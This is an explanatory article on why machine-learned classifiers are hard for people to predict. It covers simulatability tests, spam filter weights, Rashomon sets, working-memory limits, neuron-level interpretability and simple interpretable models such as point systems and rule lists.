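# Why machine-learned classifiers are hard to interpret, and what helps people predict their outputs

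## What does it mean to predict a classifier's output?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. Lenders use classifiers to sort applicants by how likely they are to repay, email providers use them to catch spam, and medical researchers have built them to sort patients by risk. In a machine-learned classifier, a training procedure derives the sorting rule from examples, rather than a person writing it, and the rule may weigh thousands of measurements at once. Research on interpretability, also called explainable AI, tries to make such programs understandable to people. One practical test of success is whether a person can say what the classifier will output for a case they have not seen it handle.

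### From features to a category

The measured properties of an input are its features: the number of times each word occurs in a text, the brightness of each pixel in an image, an applicant's debts and late payments. The simplest common design, the linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that feature, and $b$ is a constant. The total $s(x)$ is the score. If the score reaches a threshold, the classifier outputs one category; otherwise, it outputs the other. With more than two categories, it typically computes a score for each and outputs the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier makes few errors on examples whose correct categories are already known.

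The American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, a linear method (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). Suppose a lender's score is twice the number of accounts in good standing minus three times the number of late payments, and the threshold is 5. An applicant with six good accounts and two late payments scores 12 − 6 = 6 and passes. A third late payment lowers the score to 3, and the applicant fails. Each late payment lowers the score by three points for every applicant, so anyone who knows the two weights and the threshold can predict every output by mental arithmetic.

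A neural network puts layers of weighted sums between the features and the score. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and passes the result on. Without the nonlinear step, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. With it, the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another, which is called an interaction. A late payment might then lower the score slightly for an applicant with old accounts and sharply for one with new accounts, so no single number describes its effect. The number of weights also grows quickly. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used a network with two inner layers of 50 units each to classify people as earning more or less than 50,000 dollars a year. That network is tiny by modern standards, but it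 has 50 × 50 = 2,500 weights between those two layers alone.

### The output, the true answer and the reason

Predicting a classifier's output is different from working out the true answer. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. If a dog breeder recognises a husky in a snowy photograph and predicts that the classifier will output "husky", the prediction will be wrong, because the snow will make it output "wolf".

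Someone who predicts that a classifier will always give the true answer will be right exactly as often as the classifier is. If the classifier is right 95 percent of the time, that person predicts 95 percent of its outputs while knowing nothing about it, but misses every error, and errors are usually the outputs most worth foreseeing. People may well predict this way by default. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, found that people projected their own choices onto AI systems about as much as onto other people, and that their predictions were on average less accurate for the AI. The experiment tested predictions of choices, not classifications, but the same habit would mislead someone predicting a classifier's output.

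Knowing why a classifier produced an output is a third kind of knowledge. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked 27 graduate students how they thought the classifier told the animals apart. Twelve mentioned the snow or the background before seeing explanations, and 25 did after seeing which parts of each image had affected the output. For this classifier, knowing the reason is nearly enough to predict the output, because a single feature determines it.

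Knowing how a feature affects a classifier's score, and why, is usually not enough to predict its output. Lipton discusses a model by Caruana and colleagues that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. It did so because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. A doctor could know this and still be unable to say whether a particular 70-year-old with asthma would score above or below a threshold, since the score also depends on the patient's other features.

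### Simulatability

Predictability by a person is usually called simulatability, a term researchers use in a strict and a looser sense. In Lipton's strict sense, a model (the general word for what training produces) is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. On this definition, a linear classifier with very many features fails, and a compact neural network might do better. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, may be enormous even though any one input follows a single short path through it. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and another on the computation needed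 to produce one output.

Lipton also distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires that each input, weight and step have a meaning a person can grasp. A linear classifier over 20,000 words could be decomposable, since every weight belongs to a word, but nobody could add up all the weights in their head.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed experiments instead of a definition based on size. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an explanation, an input and the output, and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal changed the second task so that the researcher edits the input and the person predicts the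 new output. They found this easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits, and more recent work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task the same way. For the invented lender, forward simulation means predicting the output for a new applicant. Counterfactual simulation, in Hase and Bansal's version, means learning that an applicant with two late payments passed and predicting the output if there were a third.

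Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can use any method to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Experiments measure simulatability in this looser sense. A breeder who has learned that the wolf classifier relies on snow can simulate it in this sense without seeing its weights, but not in Lipton's stricter sense, because the classifier's features come from a large neural network.

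A person may also have no idea what the model will do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues write a person's expectations as a function

$$h: X \to O \cup \{\bot\}$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $O$ the set of outputs, and $\bot$ marks an input for which the person can infer nothing from the explanation. So an explanation can fall short in two ways. It may lead people to wrong predictions, or it may be so specific to its own case that they can make hardly any.

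### Why use prediction as the test, and what does it miss?

Predicting a classifier's output is a test of understanding because someone who has grasped the rules the classifier follows should be able to apply them to the next case. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, call such a person a "meta-predictor". The test works for any form of explanation. People will predict badly from a full printout of the weights, which is perfectly accurate but unusable, and also from a summary that is easy to follow but wrong. Liking an explanation or feeling able to predict doesn't count as passing. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measure the feeling of being able to predict separately from the demonstrated ability.

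A person can also pass the test with understanding they cannot put into words. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), by Páez, gives the example of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who watches it may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards but be unable to explain it. However, a person can also pass through habit alone. A clerk who has watched a thousand loan decisions may predict the next one quite well without knowing which features matter, and will do badly when a different kind of applicant starts to apply.

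People can also fail a prediction test despite having learned something real about the classifier. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues let participants alter texts and watch how a classifier's outputs and explanations changed. The participants' predictions on new texts were only slightly better than random guessing, and explanations did not improve them, even for linear models. A participant in such a study might know that a certain word raises the score but still predict the wrong output because they don't know the combined effect of all the other words.

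People rarely use a classifier in order to predict its output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared predicting an AI's output with using its recommendations to make decisions. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and its explanations were either photographs of similar plates or lists of ingredients. People who had to predict its output were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. Other participants saw the AI's recommendation and made the judgement themselves. When the recommendation was wrong, they still answered correctly 63 percent of the time with the photographs and 48 percent with the ingredient lists, a difference that the prediction task had not shown.

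Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to study explanations they would otherwise skim. The comparison is imperfect, since the people predicting also knew the true fat content and only 65 people made decisions with explanations. Still, it is a good reason to measure separately whether people can simulate a model, how closely they follow it, and whether they notice its mistakes, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues do in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018).

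### The proposed remedies

There are four main ways to make a classifier's outputs easier to predict. The most direct is to train a simpler model, with few enough features or rules for a person to follow. Post-hoc explanations describe a complicated model's outputs after training, without changing the model, for example by scoring how much each feature contributed. Monitoring tracks a model's inputs, outputs, confidence and errors in use, so that people learn how it usually behaves and notice when that changes. Explanations in words give the reasons for an output in ordinary sentences, now usually written by a language model.

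A transparent model, unlike a black box, lets the user see its complete calculation. Transparency does not guarantee simulatability. A lender could publish all the weights of a neural network, and applicants would still be unable to predict its decisions. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step, so it may lack faithfulness, meaning that it may not reflect what the model computes. Lipton gives the example of a system that learned to produce explanations by imitating those of human players of a game. Such explanations can sound plausible but misdescribe the program's choices. However, developers can add post-hoc explanations without making the model less accurate.

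Explanations also differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for one specific decision, and global if it describes general patterns. "The snow in this photograph pushed the output towards wolf" is a local explanation, and "The classifier outputs wolf whenever there is snow" is a global one. A person can apply the global explanation directly to the next photograph, but has to generalise from the local one, and the generalisation may fail. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map of which pixels matter to a neural network's output.

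### What a fair test needs

If people see explanations and then correctly predict 80 percent of a classifier's outputs, that figure doesn't show that the explanations helped. People might have done as well from examples alone, so a fair test needs a baseline in which they see the same examples without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants averaged between 63 and 71 percent before they had seen any explanations.

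The test cases must also be separate from the explained ones, because some explanations include the model's estimated probability, which would let participants read off the answer. In counterfactual simulation, participants can keep the explanation of the original input in view because they are predicting the output for an altered version.

When a classifier is usually right, people can predict most of its outputs by giving the true answer, without understanding how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, and anyone who simply gave the true answer would score 50 percent. For altered inputs, they made sure the output changed half the time, so always answering "same as before" would also score 50 percent. They also required an answer on every case, because if people can skip the cases they find hard, an explanation that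 applies to very few inputs will look better than it is.

Colin and colleagues tightened the design further. Hase and Bansal had tested the same people on the same cases before and after they saw explanations, and people may improve with practice alone, so Colin and colleagues assigned different people to each condition. They also gave one group an image map that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any extra picture makes people pay more attention. They report the result as a ratio:

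$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In the paper's balanced version of the wolf and husky test, people who saw no explanations initially predicted the classifier's output correctly in about 56 percent of cases, close to the rate the balancing should produce.

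Balancing a test does not remove every shortcut. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a language model, the simulator, replaces the human participant. On several balanced sets of texts, a simulator given only a description of the task and the names of the categories matched more than 70 percent of a classifier's outputs. Always giving the true answer would have matched only 50 percent, so the simulator must have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors. People could do this too, since a sarcastic film review may mislead both a reader and a classifier. Researchers using a balanced test without a baseline would attribute that agreement to the explanations.

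## Why is a classifier with thousands of features hard to follow?

In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell (2016) gives three reasons why people cannot follow a classifier. Its owner may keep it secret, and the people it affects may lack the technical skill to read it. Even a skilled person with full access may struggle, because training optimises over a great many features at once, while people reason on a small scale and look for meaning. This third problem would remain even if the owner published the code and people learned to read it.

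In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) build on Burrell's typology and argue that machine learning stands out because its rules can be too complex to grasp and can rest on relationships that people have no intuition about. They argue that secrecy and the need for expertise have little to do with machine learning in particular. A bank that decides loans from an unpublished paper rulebook is just as secretive as one that uses a machine-learned model, and it may also want to protect a trade secret or stop applicants from gaming the rules.

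### A spam filter with readable weights

Burrell's spam filter shows the mismatch in a very simple classifier. It gives each of 1,899 words a weight, which pushes an email's score towards "spam" if positive and away from it if negative. Nothing about the filter is secret, and a reader only needs to be able to add. The weights of "our", "click" and "visit" are 0.500810, 0.464474 and 0.369730. "Nigeria" has a weight of −0.001861, so it pushes the score slightly away from "spam".

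The weights for "click" and "visit" make sense, since spam often tries to get people to follow a link. The weight for "Nigeria" is more surprising, because it counts very slightly against an email being spam. Many people would expect it to count heavily towards spam, because in a notorious type of scam a stranger writes from Nigeria about a fortune that needs moving abroad. The word "our" moves the score 269 times as far as "Nigeria" does.

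Burrell tried the filter on a scam email of this type. The filter classed it as spam, but stopped doing so once Burrell removed the mentions of money and the word "please". A person recognises such an email by its story, in which a stranger mentions a fortune and asks for help. The filter has features only for the words, so someone who still finds the edited email suspicious and predicts "spam" will be wrong about the output, even if the email really is spam.

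Gmail puts a notice headed "Why is this message in Spam?" above emails it has filtered out. A typical explanation is that the email resembles others the filters have caught. This is easy to understand and may well be true, but it doesn't identify which resemblance mattered. A sender whose newsletter keeps going to spam could not use it to work out whether removing a link or rewriting the subject line would help.

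### Why a list of the top ten words can mislead

An obvious way to shorten 1,899 weights is to read only the largest. Suppose, with invented weights, that the ten most important words in a filter each add 0.4 to the score, and each of the other 1,889 words either adds or subtracts 0.03. The filter outputs "spam" if the total is above zero. Here are three emails of 150 different words each:

| Email | Top-ten words | Small words that add | Small words that subtract | Score | Output |
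|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (+1.20) | 47 (+1.41) | 100 (−3.00) | −0.39 | not spam |
| B | 3 (+1.20) | 77 (+2.31) | 70 (−2.10) | +1.41 | spam |
| C | 0 | 90 (+2.70) | 60 (−1.80) | +0.90 | spam |

Someone who knows only the top ten words would predict the same output for A and B, and would have no reason to expect "spam" for C. The list is accurate, and each word on it has more than 13 times the effect of any word not on it. But it leaves out most of what determines the score, because each email contains so many words with small effects.

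How often this happens depends on which words occur together. If each of the 147 small words in email A were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, their total would usually be within about 0.4 of zero, and the three top words would almost always decide the output. But words in real emails aren't independent. An email about a work project will contain "meeting", "attached", "draft" and "Thursday", and if the training examples included plenty of office email, most of these words will move the score in the same direction. A top-ten list is therefore least reliable for emails with a distinctive vocabulary.

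The total number of weights matters less for following one output than for predicting many. A person can check the filter's output for email A by looking up just 150 weights and adding them, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. They would need some grasp of all 1,899 to predict how the filter will treat tomorrow's emails.

### Interactions

All of this holds for a linear classifier, in which a word has the same effect in every email. A linear filter must give "free" the same weight in "are you free for a meeting", where it is harmless, as in "claim your free prize", where it suggests spam. A classifier that accounts for interactions between words can treat the two uses differently, and is often more accurate as a result.

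The price is a much longer list of possible effects. Among 1,899 words there are

$$\frac{1899 \times 1898}{2} = 1{,}802{,}151$$

pairs. Reading one pair a second without sleep would take nearly three weeks. There are also about 1.14 billion groups of three, which would take 36 years. Even a single email of 150 different words contains 11,175 pairs. Most of these interactions may be negligible, but nobody can tell which ones without looking, and a neural network doesn't hold them in a list. They come out of the combined working of its units.

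Selbst and Barocas explain this difficulty using four mathematical properties of models. In a linear model, equal changes in a feature change the score by equal amounts. In a monotonic model, the size of the change may vary, but increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction, so another late payment never helps an applicant. In a continuous model, small changes in a feature produce small changes in the score. Each of these three properties helps people extrapolate from cases they know to cases they don't. The fourth property, dimensionality, is the number of variables. The more variables there are, the harder it is to keep their interactions in mind.

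Even the simplest linear classifier ends with a discontinuous step, in which a threshold turns a smooth score into a category. If the threshold is 5, scores of 5.0 and 50 lead to the same output, but a score of 4.9 leads to a different one.

### Features without names

Developers often transform features before the classifier uses them. They might replace the 1,899 words with 50 new features, each a weighted sum of all the words. The classifier then has only 50 weights, but no ordinary phrase describes a feature made of 0.31 times "our" minus 0.12 times "Thursday" plus 1,897 other terms. To find out what the 50 features measure, a person would have to study 94,950 more weights, 1,899 for each feature.

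If every step is linear, the 50 weights can be combined into a single weight per word, which a person could work out. If there is a nonlinear step in between, as in a neural network, the weights can't be combined this way.

Networks that classify images learn their own features from the pixels. Some of these are recognisable, such as edges, but Selbst and Barocas note that others may have no equivalent in human thought and so be impossible to describe. They consider this less of a worry in fields like lending, where experts usually choose the features by hand and "length of employment" means what it says. A lender's classifier may therefore be hard to follow because of its size and the interactions between its features, even if every feature has a clear name.

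### Many equally accurate classifiers

Readable weights can also mislead when features are correlated. Take the invented lender from before, which adds two points for each account in good standing and passes applicants who score at least 5. Suppose that it also sends a reminder letter after every late payment and records the number of letters as a feature. In the training data the two numbers are always equal, so the data cannot settle how to divide three lost points between them. Here are four possible versions of the classifier, applied to someone with four good accounts and two late payments:

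| Weight of a late payment | Weight of a letter | Score if the lender sent two letters | Score if it sent none |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | −3 | 2 | 8 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| +2 | −5 | 2 | 12 |

All four versions are equally accurate on the training data because they give every applicant the same score. Someone who read the weights would explain each version differently, and would conclude from the last one that late payments help an applicant. If the lender stops sending letters, the first version will still reject this applicant, but the other three will accept them.

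In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many distinct models could achieve similar error, which he observed in linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks (*Rashomon Capacity*, 2022). He called this the Rashomon effect, a name that refers to different but equally plausible accounts of the same event. Researchers now call the set of almost equally good models for a problem its Rashomon set.

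Models in real Rashomon sets differ in their outputs as well as their weights. Researchers call the difference in outputs predictive multiplicity. A lender using one model might reject a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found such disagreement is strongest near decision boundaries, where a small change in score changes the category, and disproportionately affects people from minority groups. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that even when developers fix every design choice, the random starting values of the weights can lead training to a different result.

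The explanations differ too. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, cites studies showing that models in a Rashomon set often produce conflicting feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to an output. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) cites similar findings that the models differ in which variables they rely on most.

Once trained, the lender's classifier will usually give the same output for the same applicant every time, even if many other versions would give a different one. But knowing the subject is not enough to predict that output. An experienced loan officer may know everything about late payments and still be unable to deduce which of the four versions the lender ended up with. What people have learned about one version may also stop being true when the developers retrain it. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024)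 notes that applicants whose outputs vary most among equally good models are also more exposed to changes when a model is updated, so the steps they took to get a better decision may not help.

### Patterns that people overlook or cannot see

A classifier may rely on a pattern that a person could see but would not think to look for. For example, it may identify wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the right category in the training examples but has no lasting connection with it. People can miss even a simple shortcut like this one because they tend to look at the wolf rather than the background.

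Other patterns are too faint for people to see at all. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the arithmetic of many small weights is enough to produce one. If an attacker changes every feature of a linear classifier by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

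$$\Delta s = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in size, ignoring their signs, and the attacker changes each value by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by about 7.5. This is the same effect as in the spam filter, but with far more features and changes too small for most people to notice.

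Such alterations are rare unless someone makes them on purpose, so they matter little for predicting a classifier's output on ordinary photographs. But a classifier can use the patterns behind them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered images so that an existing classifier put them in a chosen wrong category, then labelled them with that category. The labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so it must have learned from patterns that go with the categories but that people don't perceive.

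### How many variables can a person handle?

Working memory holds the information a person is using. Cowan's 2001 review put its capacity at only about four chunks, a chunk being anything a person can treat as one item. Experts get around the limit by making bigger chunks. In an example from *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a baker treats creaming the butter, sugar and eggs as one step.

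Halford, Baker and colleagues tested how many variables people can handle when they cannot do this (*How many variables can humans process?*, 2005). They gave 30 academics unfamiliar problems about interactions between fictitious variables. Each problem included a set of graphs and an incomplete written description, which the participants had to complete to match the graphs. The interactions involved two to five variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Some said afterwards that they had lost track.

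The result is more striking because the participants were used to reading such data. But there were only 30 of them, and the researchers chose unfamiliar problems so that experience would not help. Someone who has worked with one classifier for years may have learned to treat several of its features as a single chunk, such as "a shaky credit history".

The limit also concerns variables that a person has to consider together. If five yes-or-no features interact fully, there are 32 combinations, and each may have its own effect. In a linear classifier, a person can consider the features one at a time and keep a running total, on paper if necessary, so even fifty features are not very difficult to handle. The spam filter's 1,899 weights therefore mostly strain memory and patience, while a single five-way interaction may be too hard to follow even for a person who can see all of it at once.

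People who are overloaded may not stop and say so. In its account of the study, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that a worker may instead simplify the task by leaving out some aspects, and so make the wrong decision. Someone who predicts a spam filter's output from its ten largest weights is simplifying the task in this way, because they ignore all the other weights.

### Do single neurons have understandable jobs?

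Until recently, most researchers thought that the units inside a large neural network, usually called neurons, were as hard to name as the mixed features described above. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in an image classifier that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying individual neurons and trained second models to separate the concepts.

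In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

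On this account, a neuron that seems to detect a jumble of things often started by detecting one thing and added related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single function and whether one includes weak activations.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions by other methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons work as well as the units of one popular untangling method for describing a model's computation with few parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, not only at what activates it. They found that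 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model, for instance, responds to unrelated inputs about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, came closest to a prediction test. Research agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and a second model used these to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is fairly easy to tell from a fitting passage. This measures simulatability for one neuron, with a model rather than a person making the prediction.

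If these findings hold up, they remove much of the problem of unnamed features. An investigator could look for a neuron that responds to snow and check whether it pushes the output towards "wolf", without first training a second model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that training had hidden in language models. Using neurons in this way would help people foresee errors of a particular kind.

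Understanding each feature would not make the whole network predictable to a person. Every feature in Burrell's spam filter has a clear meaning, but the filter is still hard to follow because it has so many of them. Large networks have far more. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The research group has not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90 percent, and its results don't contradict it. A person with a correct label for each of those 286,000 neurons would still have to add up their effects.

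The labelled parts may also interact. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, experimented with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal values to change what it does. One vector made a model perform four different tasks at four different strengths. Two others each made the model perform a particular task, but their sum made it perform an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they show what a network can do with its inputs rather than what it usually does, and they are not single neurons. Still, anyone predicting an output by adding up the known effects of the parts should first check that the effects combine this way.

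### Is human judgement any easier to follow?

One objection is that it is unfair to demand an account of a classifier's inner workings when nobody demands this of people, whose judgement is also opaque. A loan officer cannot list how much weight each factor had in a decision, and may have thought of the reasons they give afterwards. Appeal courts review a judge's stated reasons and the result without examining the mental process behind them.

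The objection is a good reply to anyone who would ban every classifier that people cannot follow step by step. It doesn't help people predict a classifier's outputs, though, because people don't predict each other by following the steps. They know roughly what other people notice and care about, and they can ask themselves what they would do in the other's place. A colleague can guess that a loan officer will hesitate over an applicant who has just lost a job, and won't change their mind because the application contains the word "our". People who predict a classifier the same way will expect it to label a scam as spam with or without the word "please", but removing that word may change the label.

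In other ways a classifier is easier to study than a loan officer. A researcher can test it on ten thousand altered applications in an afternoon, without fatigue or memory of earlier applications affecting the results. Whether these advantages outweigh the lack of common ground depends on having the access and time to use them, which applicants usually lack.

### Too complex to grasp, or contrary to intuition

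Calling a classifier incomprehensible can mean two things, which Selbst and Barocas argue law and research have often confused. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complicated and interdependent for a person to work through. It is nonintuitive if a person can see what the rule is but cannot make sense of why it should hold. As an example of a nonintuitive rule, Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Hardly anyone could say why that rule works, even though it is easy to apply.

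People struggle to predict a classifier's outputs mainly because the model is inscrutable. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when people can no longer simulate it, though they allow that someone may still know how a few features affect the output without being able to handle every combination. A nonintuitive rule is hard to guess, but people can use it once they have been told about it. For example, they can quickly learn that "Nigeria" barely counts in Burrell's filter, or that the pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma.

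People need a usable description of an inscrutable model's rules, but for a nonintuitive model they need an explanation of why the rules are what they are. That explanation may lie outside the model, in how its developers collected the data and what they trained it to do. Selbst and Barocas doubt that a classifier's rules would make sense even if it relied only on causes rather than correlations, as some critics would require, because the causes of human behaviour can be as intricate and unexpected as any correlation. A lender could restrict its classifier to proven causes of default and still end up with more of them, interacting in more ways, than a loan officer could keep in mind.

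## Are simpler classifiers easier to predict?

If a classifier is hard to predict because it has too many features and interactions, the obvious remedy is to train one with fewer. Researchers often call whole families of models interpretable, including sparse linear models, decision trees, rule lists and additive models. Doshi-Velez and Kim pointed out that this leaves open whether every model in a family is equally interpretable. For example, a person can follow a decision tree of five questions but not one of fifty thousand. How much a family helps depends on how much work it takes to compute one output by hand, and how fast that work grows with the size of the model.

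### Point systems

A linear classifier is sparse if most of its weights are zero, so only a few features affect the score. A point system is a sparse linear classifier whose weights are small whole numbers. Doctors have devised hundreds of point systems by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that the RiskSLIM algorithm derived from data. This system estimates the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. People get one point for being 18 to 24 at release, one for a past arrest under a local ordinance, and up to two for the number of past arrests. They lose a point for being 40 or older.

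| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old whose only past arrest was under a local ordinance scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1 percent. If a court treats anything above 50 percent as "high risk", a clerk can predict the output in a few seconds.

Each extra item adds one small sum, so the work grows slowly. Most people could probably manage about ten items in their heads and a hundred on paper. Weights with long decimals lower these limits, but rounding the weights of an ordinary linear classifier tends to make it less accurate. RiskSLIM instead searches for good whole-number weights from the start.

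### Decision trees and rule lists

A person using a decision tree answers only the questions along one path, which ends in a category. A tree with 10 levels of questions never takes more than 10 answers, but it can have 1,024 endings, and a tree with 20 levels can have more than a million. Someone with a diagram of the larger tree could still work out one output in a minute or two, but nobody could remember enough of the tree to predict outputs without the diagram.

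Trees can also be larger than necessary. Older training methods choose one condition at a time and never go back to look for a better combination. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies to a case decides the output. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

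1. If the person is male and 18 to 20, output "arrest".
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, output "arrest".
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, output "arrest".
4. Otherwise, output "no arrest".

A 22-year-old with two past offences gets "arrest", but a 24-year-old with the same record gets "no arrest". This interaction between age and record is easy to see in a list this short. Long lists are harder because a rule takes effect only when no rule above it applies. To know what rule 40 does, a person has to keep the first 39 in mind. A rule set has no order: if any rule applies, the classifier outputs one category, and otherwise it outputs the other. A person can so read each rule by itself, but still has to check all of them before concluding that none applies.

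CORELS keeps its lists short by looking for the one that minimises

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$s(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

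Each function $f_i$ depends on only one feature, and training determines its shape. In the hypothetical lender's model, the curve for the age of an applicant's oldest account might rise steeply for five years and then level off, which a single weight could not express. To compute an output, a person finds the applicant's value on each graph, reads off the height of the curve there, adds the heights and compares the total with the threshold.

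With ten smooth curves this takes a few minutes, and someone who uses the model often may learn the shapes by heart. Jagged curves are much harder to learn, because a person who knows the heights at 40 and 50 can infer little about the height at 45. Developers can also allow for interactions by adding a function for each pair of features, which they can draw as a contour map, but with twenty features that adds 190 graphs.

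Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular training methods produce contour maps too irregular for people to interpret or check against what they know of the subject. Koike restricted each map to a single smooth hump, which can be lopsided. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

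Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models like these instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, so any explanation used alongside a black box must be wrong about some inputs. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, someone who relies on it will mispredict one output in ten without knowing which ones.

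An explanation can match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model that used race could reproduce most of the first model's outputs, but "this person will be arrested because they are black" would be a false explanation of the first model's prediction, because that model doesn't use race as an input.

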